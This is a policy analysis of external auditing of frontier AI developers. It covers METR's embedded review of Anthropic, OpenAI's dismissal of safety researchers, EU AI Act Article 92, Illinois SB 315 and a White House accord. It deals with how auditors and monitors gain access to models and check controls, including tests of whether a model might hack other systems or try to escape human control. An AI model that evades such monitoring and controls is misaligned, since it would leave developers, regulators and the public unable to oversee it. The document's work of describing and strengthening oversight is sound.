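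One comparison between the public and private versions of a risk report did become public. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double, though still large. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers would have been unlikely to guess a figure that close to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

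The redactions prevent other researchers from checking METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR has no agreed standard like the ones accountants use to check a company's figures, so it has to decide for itself what the evidence means. Cotra thinks the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

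Cotra is right that confidential audits can't replace public research, but they are still better than relying on the company's word alone. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors seems justified here, because competitors could use evidence about what makes AI research faster to speed up their own. One option is to let a second evaluator, with no connection to METR, read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.

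### OpenAI's dismissals and staff who talk to evaluators

An AI auditor with good access may still learn little if employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

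OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

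Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. An audit contract could help by stating which channels employees should use and what they need permission to share. It could also forbid the developer from punishing anyone who follows those rules. The developer would also benefit, because it could point to a specific rule if someone broke it.

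### How METR's position differs from a monitor's

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. SQM and HSBC also consented to their monitors, but they did so to settle criminal charges and couldn't withdraw partway through. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That's a fair objection to the comparison, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in writing that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR published its November finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had been calling for AI development to slow down.

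Companies pay their own monitors, at rates that prosecutors or a judge may control. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Candidates for monitor must certify two years without ties to the company. Few people can evaluate frontier models, so AI auditors may struggle to meet that standard, but they could at least keep anyone with a close friend or partner at a developer off that developer's audits.

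SQM's monitor had the right to interview any employee it reasonably requested, and Apple's monitor could go to a judge if an interview was blocked. In 2025, METR relied mostly on volunteers and spoke to one person. Its embedded staff can presumably now talk to many more, but Anthropic has only encouraged its employees to help. The announced terms give METR no way to require an interview with a particular engineer who declines.

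METR publishes more of its work than most corporate monitors do. SQM's and HSBC's monitors reported in confidence, and members of Microsoft's Technical Committee couldn't make public statements about their work. METR has published even its harshest reviews, with an account of how it worked and what influence Anthropic had over the text. However, a developer that expects publication has more reason to limit what the evaluator sees. HSBC's monitor gained access to records in several countries by promising secrecy.

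Corporate monitors and METR differ most in what they can do when a company refuses to give them information. A monitor can report the refusal to prosecutors, who may extend the monitorship or pursue the charges. The UAW's monitor got a judge to order the union to hand over its files. METR can tell the public that it didn't get what it needed, decline to agree with the company's conclusion, or leave. Any of these could embarrass a developer that wants to be trusted, but none would get METR the missing evidence.

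## What audit laws and the White House accord say about access

METR can't make Anthropic hand over missing evidence, but a legislature can give an outsider that power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to AI models under the EU's AI Act. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to give an AI auditor access every year. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, though no law requires them to keep that promise.

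### The European Commission's power to open a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a *general-purpose* model, one that can do many kinds of task. The office usually starts by asking the developer for documents and other information under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can examine the model itself if that information isn't enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The EU's Digital Omnibus package had by then amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page marks no change to this article.

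Article 92 provides for access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other programs use the model, so it often gives only black-box access. As with Google's Technical Committee, a right to source code doesn't clearly cover the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removes that doubt. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use.

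The Commission can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees". If a developer's own researchers can fine-tune a model, the Commission could presumably ask to fine-tune it too, although the regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning. It doesn't mention training data or deployment logs either. The Commission could argue that employees' access includes them, or request them as information under Article 91.

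The regulation also covers some practical problems that outside evaluators have had. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the model's speed and capacity, and the developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A developer that switched the Commission to a weaker model under heavy load would probably break this rule. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record the tests. Turning off logging is much simpler than using a secure enclave, but the Commission has to either trust the developer to do it or check the system itself.

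#### What happens if the developer refuses

A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

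A rich developer might prefer paying a fine to giving access to its model. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the European market even before it opens formal proceedings.

#### Outside experts and trade secrets

The Act gives the Commission explicit authority to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It lacked that authority when it tried to give a private trustee access to Microsoft's source code. In judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which seems necessary because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. The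 Commission chooses the expert, but the developer can object.

Companies cannot refuse access on grounds of commercial secrecy, but Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only what is strictly necessary. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment. If the Commission opens proceedings and later wants to disclose information a company considers confidential, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections. In the UAW case only the judge could overrule an objection, but the Commission can do so itself if it gives reasons and waits at least another week before disclosing the information.

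People who give the Commission evidence against a developer have less protection. Once the developer receives preliminary findings, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, apart from the Commission's internal papers and its correspondence with other authorities. They can't show the documents to the developer's staff. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm outweighs its importance to the defence. The developer's lawyers will therefore probably be able to read any confidential finding an AI auditor gives the Commission.

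Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions legal privilege. In competition investigations, EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers about its defence, but not its communications with in-house lawyers or with lawyers who aren't qualified in Europe. If the courts apply the same rules here, an American developer might have to give the Commission a memo from its general counsel that it could withhold in California. This would mostly affect documents requested under Article 91, since a model's weights contain no legal advice.

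#### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission will probably use Article 92 sparingly, so most outside testing in Europe will depend on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

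Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models should bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The evaluators should get the access their methods need, which can include activations, gradients and logits, a version of the model with few safeguards, and information about the training data and earlier tests. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, far more than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

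Under the Code, developers should also give some independent evaluators free access for research after a model's release, and should not retaliate against those who test in good faith and publish what they find. These are better terms than most evaluators have had. But the Code repeatedly uses the word "adequate", and the developer is the first to judge what is adequate. An evaluator who disagrees can complain to the AI Office, but can't enforce the Code directly.

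### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). The law applies the requirement to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer that kept all its models below that compute threshold would avoid the audit, however capable the models were.

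From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Each year they must hire a third party to audit whether they have done so. The audit is therefore mainly about the company's conduct. An auditor could conclude that a developer had fully followed its framework even if the framework was poor, though the report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

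#### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention weights, source code, deployment logs or interviews. If a developer had promised in its framework to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor could argue that it needed to rerun some of the tests. The developer could reply that the test records were enough, and the Act doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

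The developer can also impose security rules, including "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", along with confidentiality requirements and review on its own premises. These rules could be stricter than those in OpenAI's inspection room, where the publishers' experts could take notes. At their strictest, they would also conflict with the Act's requirement that the audit follow generally accepted auditing standards. Under those standards, an auditor should normally keep enough records for another experienced auditor to understand the work. A sensible compromise would be to keep the auditor's papers on the developer's premises, under the auditor's control.

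Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* summarizes the Act's rules on who can audit a developer. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. But the developer chooses the auditor without the state's approval, and the Act doesn't stop it from choosing a less demanding one the next year. US prosecutors, by contrast, can reject every candidate a company proposes as its monitor.

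#### Redactions, privilege and refusals

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material where "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

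State officials receive the redacted copy too. The Act gives them no automatic right to the full report, though any unredacted copy they obtain is exempt from Illinois's freedom-of-information law. The exemption also covers the auditor's notes and working papers, so a journalist couldn't use that law to get them, whereas 100Reporters used the federal law to get parts of the Siemens monitor's records. The exemption doesn't stop someone suing the developer from demanding the auditor's papers in court.

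METR could read the text Anthropic redacted and say publicly whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. The Illinois Act doesn't guarantee auditors that right. Auditors should ask for it in their contracts, because otherwise the only outsiders who know what was redacted may be unable to discuss it.

None of the Act's main provisions mentions privilege. A developer could argue that legal advice isn't "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the auditor might need an incident report that a lawyer had written. The Act also has no provision preserving privilege when a developer shows privileged material to the auditor, whereas federal law preserves it when a bank shows such material to its examiners. The developer could argue that it hadn't waived privilege because the Act forced it to disclose the material, but a court might answer that the developer should have objected first.

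An auditor who is refused access has some leverage. The Act requires the developer to give the auditor access, and the report must describe any material departure from the Act's requirements in this area, so the auditor would have to report a serious refusal. The state's attorney general could then argue that the developer hadn't had the audit the law required, and seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. These sums are small for companies of this size, which would probably worry more about bad publicity.

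The Act also protects safety employees who report serious dangers or violations, but its list of people they can report to doesn't include the auditor. A separate amendment to the state's whistleblower law may cover reports to the auditor, since it bars retaliation for disclosing a violation of the Act in good faith and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure.

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law gives outside auditors a right of access.

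### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements.

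Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they hack into other systems, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

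Reporting to independent directors usefully gives the auditor a route around the managers responsible for a failure. An appeals judge criticized Apple's monitor for trying to use such a route. But the accord doesn't require the auditor to report to the government or the public. The accord's test also depends heavily on what the company intended. A filter meant to catch only half of all dangerous requests would be operating as intended if it caught half.

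The published terms don't cover what the auditor can see, so the auditor might work inside the company for months with access to the weights, or spend a week reading policies. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

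Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then review them favourably, or leave the biggest risks out of its scope. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance services, so stricter qualifications might well bring it business. The objection is still right, and nothing in the accord requires a company to tell readers who did an assessment or what it left out.

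#### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced several on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each should also announce by then how and when it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

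Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the standards are due, so the contracts may have to define the work before anyone knows what the auditors will measure the controls against. The companies could solve this by letting the auditor expand the scope once the standards exist.

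A company that ignored the accord would face little beyond embarrassment, but one that lied about its audit might face legal consequences. From January 2027, the Illinois Act will prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties from large developers that make them. The rule could cover a false claim that an auditor had approved a developer's bioweapon safeguards.

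### How the terms compare

| | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The Commission, if it uses outside experts | The developer | The developer |
| What the developer opens | What the Commission specifies, up to employees' level of access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No published terms |
| Privilege | No provision | No provision | No published terms |
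| Secrecy | Experts must keep secrets; the Commission gives notice before disclosing claimed secrets | The developer can restrict notes and copies, and redacts the published report | No published terms |
| Remedy for refusal | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possible penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no procedure for settling disputes | None announced |

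The Commission has by far the deepest access, but it doesn't have to evaluate any particular model. Illinois requires an audit every year, but it is less certain what the auditor will see. The two could complement each other for a developer that operates in both places. If an Illinois auditor published a report showing that the developer had refused to let anyone rerun its tests, the AI Office would have a good reason to ask for the model itself.

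An audit under the accord won't replace the one Illinois requires. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reporting are equivalent. The accord has no published requirement to report incidents. A company hiring its auditor this month could still write the Illinois terms on access, competence and financial independence into the contract, and add the right to test the model. It would have a year to find out where those terms cause trouble before the law requires them.
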